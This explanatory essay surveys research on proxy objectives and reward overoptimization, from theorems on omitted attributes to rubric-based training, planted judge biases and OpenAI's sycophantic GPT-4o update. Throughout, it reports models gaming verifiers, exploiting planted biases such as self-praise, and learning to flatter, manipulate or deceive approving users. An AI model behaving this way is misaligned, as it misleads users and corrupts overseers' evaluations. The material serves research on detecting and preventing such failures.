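In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy that omits some of the things a person values. They describe the world by $L$ attributes. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute, but a resource constraint stops her from having more of everything. The proxy depends on only $J < L$ of these attributes. An AI changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how the AI does this.

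Their first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the AI could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise its score.

Say that the founder has 18 hours a day to divide between launch work $w$, sleep $s$ and family $f$, and that her true objective is

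$$U = \ln w + \ln s + \ln f.$$

Because of the logarithms, each additional hour spent on an activity is worth less than the one before, and the loss grows without limit as the time for any activity approaches zero. The proxy counts only launch hours, and each one the assistant adds takes half an hour from sleep and half an hour from family.

| Launch hours (the proxy) | Sleep | Family | True utility $U$ |
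|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.26 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 5.35 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 5.26 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4.56 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.93 |
| 15.99 | 2.005 | 0.005 | −1.83 |

The first two hours help, because the founder was neglecting the launch. The benefit is gone by the eighth launch hour, and her utility $U$ falls without limit as launch work approaches 16 hours. Adding sleep to the proxy does not prevent this, even though the proxy then weights two of her three values exactly as she does. The assistant moves toward nine hours of work, nine hours of sleep and no time with family, and $U$ again falls without limit.

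Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. The first is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level. The converse also holds, so without compactness harm is no longer guaranteed. The founder's case meets the conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of its hours, which has no lower limit.

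The size of the loss depends on these conditions. If the founder cannot sleep less than five hours and her family insists on at least two hours at home, the assistant has to stop at eleven launch hours. Her utility is then 4.70, which is worse than where she started but not catastrophic. If hours of work, sleep and family time were interchangeable to her, every division of the day would be worth the same, and reallocating her time could not hurt her, whatever proxy the assistant used.

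Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resources an attribute's *sensitivity*. In the example, sensitivity is one divided by the hours, so it starts at 1/4 for work, 1/8 for sleep and 1/6 for family. Optimizing launch hours helps as long as they are what she most lacks. The same thing happens in their example of a recommender system, whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and each time true utility eventually fell below its starting point.

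One remedy they examine is to forbid the AI from changing anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the founder's day is already full, so under this rule the assistant could not find her any extra launch time. Another remedy is to let her revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revisions alone don't guarantee that she benefits, because a wasteful AI could destroy a lot of sleep for a tiny gain in launch time before the first revision. In the worst case, her best option is to switch it off immediately. If the AI wastes nothing, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes makes her better off for a while, and she can replace that proxy before it stops helping.

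Combining the two remedies works best. The founder names her most and least sensitive attributes, work and sleep, and has the assistant hold family time at six hours. The assistant then moves two hours from sleep to work, which leaves six hours each for work, sleep and family time, the best possible division. But she has to know which attributes to protect, and the original problem was that her list was incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the AI must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

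### The overoptimization curves

A reward model learned from human ratings has errors of many sizes in many places, though it does not usually omit an attribute altogether. Experiments are needed to measure how fast these errors do damage. Collecting enough human ratings for such an experiment would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

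They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n* selection writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the original model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n they computed as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

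The constant $a$ sets the early gain, and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the gain peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and is back to zero at $d = 10$. The table also gives a reinforcement-learning curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
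|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | −1.51 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 | −2.91 |

These coefficients are only illustrative. To reach $d = 5$ by best-of-n, the assistant would have to write about 200 billion answers to each request. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$ ($d \approx 3.2$). It held, which is good evidence for a formula chosen by trial and error, but the unlimited losses at large $d$ are extrapolated.

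Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As they grew, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, while $a$ changed smoothly for best-of-n and hardly changed for reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in $a$ to regressional failure, and think extremal failure accounts for most of $b$. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because they were better in its training data, and the optimized model then writes answers so long that this no longer holds.

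One result fits the second premise poorly. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between its proxy and true rewards was also about the same, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that the curves could stop holding once models can.

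The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the human ratings, the error that matters most for fuzzy tasks. Its gold model is correct by definition, but the founder's ratings can be wrong about what she wants. A reward model that reproduced her ratings perfectly would show no overoptimization in this setup, but the assistant could still exploit her mistakes.

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

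Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}.$$

The part about $K$ reproduces the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The part about $M$ reflects the comparisons' limited coverage, since $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. An optimizer has no basis for choosing among any others, and the best of $2M$ random draws improves very slowly as $M$ grows. In the version of the model where every compared answer is relevant to the request, 600 comparisons cap the gain at 3.8 standard deviations of true reward, and 300,000 cap it at 5.2. Moving further from the original model than the limit set by $\ln M$ brings no more gain and risks overoptimization.

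Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best achievable reward, compared with 99.0 percent for $\ln M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the practical lesson that rating ten times as many drafts would give the founder little more room for optimization. Their ratings again came from a model, and they have not yet repeated the test with people.

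New ratings in the right places may achieve more. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ stages and trains a new reward model on new feedback at each, the reinforcement-learning formula gains the term $b\,d\ln k$. Two stages would raise the table's reward at $d = 5$ from 0.98 to 2.71. Gao and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage, but did not test it. The prediction agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that revising a proxy can keep it useful.

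### When further optimization is harmless

The calculation about the founder's moods assumed normally distributed noise, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law under this assumption. But they find that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, huge errors are more common than hugely good options, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value.

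Suppose the true worth of launch plans is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The founder rates nearly all of them accurately, but one plan in 10,000 contains something that inflates its rating by between 50 and 5,000 points, whatever the plan is worth. An assistant that picks the highest-rated of a hundred plans will almost certainly encounter none of these and choose a plan worth close to 10. An assistant that searches a million will find about a hundred of them and choose the most inflated, which is worth 5 on average, no better than a plan picked at random. The result is disastrous only if whatever inflates the rating also does harm, as taking hours from sleep does.

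A proxy can also be safe because it accounts properly for uncertainty. In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer unlike anything in the data gets only an average score. For such a proxy, the expected proxy reward of any policy equals its expected true reward. As optimization gets stronger, expected true reward therefore levels off once the information in the data is used up, and it never falls, however imperfect the data were. This extends the remedy in *Embedded Agency* to every kind of error, but it requires correct beliefs about answers that nobody has rated, and real reward models are often confident about exactly those answers.

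A stricter condition is that, for any two policies, switching to the one with the higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of a 2022 result by Skalse and others, this holds only if the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order, apart from trivial cases. Nobody can expect that for a personal assistant. The weaker conditions are more realistic, and developers can work toward them by, for example, setting minimum levels for the things a proxy omits or training a reward model to represent its uncertainty.

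### Whether "almost right yet disastrous" is a general truth

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to prove the second premise. It considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes, which is the broad kind of objective. The paper defines catastrophe by comparing a random policy with a random objective. A robot with a random, untrained policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective may rearrange the world beyond recognition. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the performance levels of these two robots.

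Their theorem concerns how much information the proxy reward $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $v$ is approximately the value of optimizing a random objective, and $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. $p$ appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so must convey something about very many of them.

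With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two options conveys at most one bit, so the founder would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is too many for her but not for a large company. Marklund and colleagues suggest a figure of millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a firm's software. They assume that safe outcomes are so rare that singling one out could take terabytes, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

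The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the founder's approval of one launch would be no evidence about the reward of an identical launch a day later. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the bound stays enormous. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A capable assistant could nearly always produce some quarter in which nobody gets hurt, even though it could hardly ever produce one exact sequence of emails and sales. If all such quarters count as one group, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem is valid, but whether it describes real assistants depends on how well a learned reward generalizes to outcomes unlike those in its training data.

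In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues show that gentle optimization can help however little information the designer can convey. Some proxy will beat the uninformed baseline if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that baseline, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The law doesn't give the founder a way to find that proxy or decide how gentle to be, and they acknowledge that holding the agent back also limits what it can deliver.

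Strongly optimizing an almost-right objective is therefore provably disastrous for certain proxies, chiefly those that ignore something valuable that the learner can use up without limit. This is not true of a proxy whose errors are modest, independent noise. In experiments with learned reward models, strong optimization tends to do harm, but the measured damage is worse answers rather than catastrophe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes more generally that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, though he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable in restricted ones. The founder's assistant is closer to the dangerous case because the founder could not list everything she cares about. If the assistant is weak, the harm is limited because she falls asleep at her desk or her family complains, and she changes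 the instructions. A stronger assistant might find ways around those limits, which is the best reason to expect the danger to grow with capability.

### Many requirements in place of one proxy

Most of these results assume a single score to push upward. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace it with a large collection of requirements. Each consists of a way to measure loss $\ell$, a distribution of situations $\mathcal D$ in which to measure it, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable loss. For the founder, one requirement might limit how often the assistant double-books her in ordinary weeks. Another might limit how often it misleads the press in situations chosen to tempt it. If $\mathcal T$ is the distribution from which requirements come, the aim is to find a model $h$ that minimizes

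$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big],$$

the chance that it violates a randomly drawn requirement.

The framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, is named after *probably approximately correct* learning, the standard theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new examples. In Aligned-PAC learning, success must also carry over to new requirements. The main illustration is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. A model that predicts routine driving slightly better can have a lower average loss than a safer model, even if it is much worse at avoiding rare hazards. With a separate threshold for each, improving routine driving beyond its threshold brings no benefit and cannot make up for failing on hazards.

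Thresholds would also help in the founder's case. If the requirement is six launch hours a day, the assistant has no reason to seek a seventh, even if everyone forgot to mention her family. The threshold doesn't protect her family time, but it removes the pressure to use it up.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing such a system needs. Suppose a finished assistant is tested on 120 freshly drawn requirements, with 35 new cases for each. If it violates more than 5 percent of all requirements by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 120. Measuring how much worse the assistant does on all requirements than on those used in training takes more data. Their simplest method needs about 14,000 fresh requirements and 560,000 cases to estimate that gap to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. With a more efficient method, the number of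 cases grows with the inverse square of the allowed error instead of the inverse cube, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. The number of fresh requirements must also grow with the inverse square.

Five percent is a loose standard for ruling out disasters. The requirements that the assistant fails might include the one against misleading the press. Somebody would have to write about six million requirements to bring the fraction down to one in a million by the same test. A developer can instead give more weight in $\mathcal T$ to the requirements that are dangerous to fail, but only after thinking of them.

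Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method, *proxy-boosting*. It trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, checks the model on fresh cases, gives more weight to the requirements the model did badly on, and repeats. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each job. If a single model could meet all the training requirements with room to spare, and each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result, the system provably meets every training requirement on average over that random choice. With 100 requirements, 95 percent confidence and 0.1 of slack left after training errors, the guarantee requires about 24,000 rounds. Each round is a full training problem, so a developer of large models would need far fewer rounds to be enough in practice.

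The proof covers only the requirements used in training. How many requirements a learner must see before it also does well on unseen ones is not known in general, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the principal open problem. Every guarantee is also relative to $\mathcal T$, the distribution of requirements. If no requirement in $\mathcal T$ concerns family, an assistant can pass every test and still leave the founder no time at home. An omitted requirement can therefore cause the same failure as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attribute. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they note that it may share the learner's blind spots.

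The validation results also assume that the distribution stays fixed while the assistant works. An assistant that manages someone's days for months may change what that person wants, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. If the assistant keeps filling the founder's evenings, she may come to see evenings at home as wasted time, and the requirements she writes next year will reflect that.

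## How fuzzy tasks are scored, and what training on the scores produces

Developers already train language models on lists of written requirements, though in a cruder form than Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose. Developers give each requirement a weight, add up the weighted scores and train the model to raise the total, so doing well on some requirements can make up for failing others. They also train on users' reactions, learned reward models and overall ratings from other language models. All of these are proxies for what people want. In several recent experiments, researchers track such a proxy through training and compare it with a second judgment of the same replies.

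### Four ways to put a number on a reply

Suppose the founder's packaging supplier writes that her boxes will be ten days late, and she asks the assistant what to do. The easiest score to collect for the assistant's answer is her own reaction, such as a thumbs-up, which she gives before she can know whether the advice will work.

A learned reward model predicts such reactions to replies that nobody rated, but it gives each reply only a number, without reasons. If the model has learned to favor replies that open with sympathy, people can't tell from the number alone.

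A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging replies to one request. A second language model, the *verifier*, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Anyone can read the criteria and see why a reply scored well. The method also works in fields such as medicine, where many questions have no answer key. Few developers can afford to have experts write criteria for thousands of requests, so language models often write the rubrics too.

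A *free-form judge* is a language model that grades the reply without a rubric. It can penalize faults that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to find out what its grade depends on. In the rubric experiments below, free-form judges evaluate the trained model but are not used to train it.

### Scoring one reply with a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The verifier's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds for the reply and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

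$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. A reply earns points for each good thing it contains and each bad thing it avoids.

Suppose the assistant answers that the launch is three weeks away and that the founder could pay $900 for air freight or use a local printer. It doesn't give the local printer's price. It also says, falsely, that her contract entitles her to a refund for late delivery. The table shows the verdicts of a careful verifier that has read the contract and a lenient one that hasn't.

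| Criterion | Weight | Careful verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to get boxes sooner, with the cost of each | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says how much time is left before the launch | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a draft email to the supplier | 2 | No | No |
| Is clearly organized | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false claim about the contract | −5 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 15, ignoring signs. The careful verifier awards 3 + 1 = 4 points, so the reward is 4/15, or 0.27. The lenient one awards 4 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 13 points, so the reward is 13/15, or 0.87.

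Training then samples several replies to the same request and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With the lenient verifier, the assistant's reward would not rise if it looked up the printer's price or stopped inventing refunds. Adding a draft email would raise the reward to 1, whether or not the founder wanted one. Even the careful verifier has no criterion for whether the founder should postpone the launch.

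### When the verifier is too generous

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated verifier mistakes in applying the rubric from omissions in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies on the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards.

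Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92 percent in both subjects. To see what happened during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had rejected at one checkpoint and credited at the next, 25 steps later. They then computed what share of this new credit the panel rejected. With $N_k = 1$ for a newly credited criterion and $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members rejected it, the *exploitation rate* is

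$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A criterion isn't counted as rejected if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate probably understates the problem.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end, the panel judged most of the model's newly gained credit to be undeserved. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rate also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues similarly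 found that a larger language model exploited its reward model about as much as a smaller one.

The weakly supervised model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. It then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, while the score from the weak verifier kept rising. This is the kind of overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured, at a stage where the damage is still mild. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to it.

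Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them, as with the printer without a price. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something the reply never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that the mistakes come more from the task of checking rubrics than from the quirks of one model.

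A verifier's accuracy on ordinary replies poorly predicted how reliable it would be in training. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and as many by science experts, the strong verifier and each panel member scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with the experts. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A developer with only those scores might reasonably choose the weak verifier because it was cheaper, and would then have trained on about seven times as many undeserved credits as with the strong one.

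Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric shown, then computed the log-probability the same model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference between the two, averaged over each piece of text, shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score. Under the weak verifiers, it leveled off or reversed partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop.

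### When the rubric leaves something out

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The ratings given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse than the original.

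| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things a reply should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6 percent to avoiding errors and other faults. A rubric writer can list the symptoms an answer should mention, but could hardly list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Because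 the rubrics gave little weight to brevity and accuracy, training made answers more complete at the expense of both. This is a mild, real example of the omitted attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze.

A better verifier reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the drop was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone. In science, it shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31, but the trained model still won only 37.6 percent of free-form comparisons with the original.

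How much worse the trained answers were is less certain. The free-form judges had instructions to mark down padding and to put a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That may be what a patient needs, but it somewhat favors the original model's short answers. On HealthBench questions, the same judges rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall, even though it scored clearly higher than the original on the physicians' rubrics. No human expert compared the two models' answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Still, the two ways of judging gave results that differed widely and consistently, so at least one of them is a bad target for training.

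### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases, which makes it hard to say when a model has begun to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. Their reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

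where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is a normal rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen irrelevant feature in the reply. They set the bonus $\alpha$ to 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words (a *lexical* bias), phrases of blessing (*tone*), praise of the reply itself, and a fixed output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

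In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the biased score kept rising while the normal score leveled off or fell. The model did not learn to exploit tone on the instruction task or format on the health task, and Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare there for the model to find them in the time available. The table shows results for the six settings and for comparison runs without a planted bias. The test scores come from IFBench for the instruction task and HealthBench for the health task, and can be compared only within the same task.

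| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, none | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health, none | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
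| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction task and 42.8 on the health task. All three biased runs on the instruction task therefore lowered its score, as did self-praise on the health task.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps, with 1 meaning no difference. Within each task, features with higher ratios were exploited earlier. A feature that often accompanies good replies becomes more common as the model learns to write them, so it earns the bonus more often. For example, if the founder's assistant ends its better answers with a summary, a verifier's hidden bias toward summaries will make them spread quickly. A bias toward self-praise may go unnoticed for hundreds of steps if the assistant seldom praises itself in good answers, and then do more damage,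 as it did here on both tasks.

Once the model had found a bias, its abilities limited how fast it could exploit that bias. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95 percent of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66 percent for the format. Exploitation of the format bias also grew much more slowly than that of the other biases. A more capable model would presumably have had less trouble with the format.

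Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent that reads training logs and tries to find the step where exploitation began, without knowing which bias they had planted. Its best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, and 82 of those came from the gradual format run. General coding agents were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps, and two simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six cases. The agent can therefore find a bias that is strong and acts alone. Ordinary judges have many weak biases at once, and Wang and colleagues leave mixtures of biases to future work.

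### Rubric dropout

A model can more easily exploit a criterion that appears in the reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a new random part of each rubric at each step. It scores all replies to the same request on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison between them fair.

The reasoning behind this compares two replies that are ahead of their group for different reasons. Let $\delta_k$ be how far a reply is above the group's average on criterion $k$, so that its lead is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the lead that remains has

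$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Say $f$ is 0.5 and both replies lead by 10 points. The first gets its whole lead from one heavily weighted criterion, so its lead is 10 in half the steps and 0 in the rest, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The second leads by one point on each of ten criteria, so its lead also averages 5, but with a standard deviation of only 1.6. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the reply that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works and don't claim to have established it.

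They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the same replies at about 20 times the price. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. In science, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

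When about half the criteria were dropped, the stronger judge's scores over steps 400 to 600 averaged 30.1 percent in medicine and 57.4 percent in science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 percent when none were dropped. The science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

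Rubrics often contain nearly identical criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward clear organization, independent dropout at 50 percent removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called *block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together, so it removes all three about half the time. Block dropout improved results further in both subjects and at every model size. Yang and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the criteria on which replies differed most. That did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because those were the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

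Dropout mainly slows the decline and hardly changes the best score a model reaches, so stopping training at the right moment would help more. In science, the model without dropout peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200, while the dropout run later averaged 57.4 percent. Dropout is useful when developers can't tell where the peak is, but they can stop near it if they regularly check the model with a better judge or use the warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

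### Training on what users like

A user who gives a thumbs-up is also a biased judge, and her biases may vary with her mood and circumstances. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated users' approval and found that the models learned to flatter, manipulate and deceive users who rewarded short-sighted advice. The models learned to identify these users even when they were rare. The same year, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on the approval of human evaluators with limited time made it better at convincing them that its answers were right, but didn't make the answers right more often.

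OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or helpfulness. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

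According to OpenAI's early assessment of the cause, quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as adding that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The main signal was also a proxy, but its errors apparently differed from the users' errors.

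OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But OpenAI's automated evaluations showed nothing wrong, and users who tried the new version liked it, so the company released it. The user trial couldn't have revealed the flaw, because it measured users' immediate approval, which the new reward had trained the model to increase.

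In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with advice that users soon regret, but it also moves the training toward the broad end of Cotra's spectrum, where an assistant has more time to influence its user's satisfaction. The case is good evidence that approval can mislead a careful developer, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

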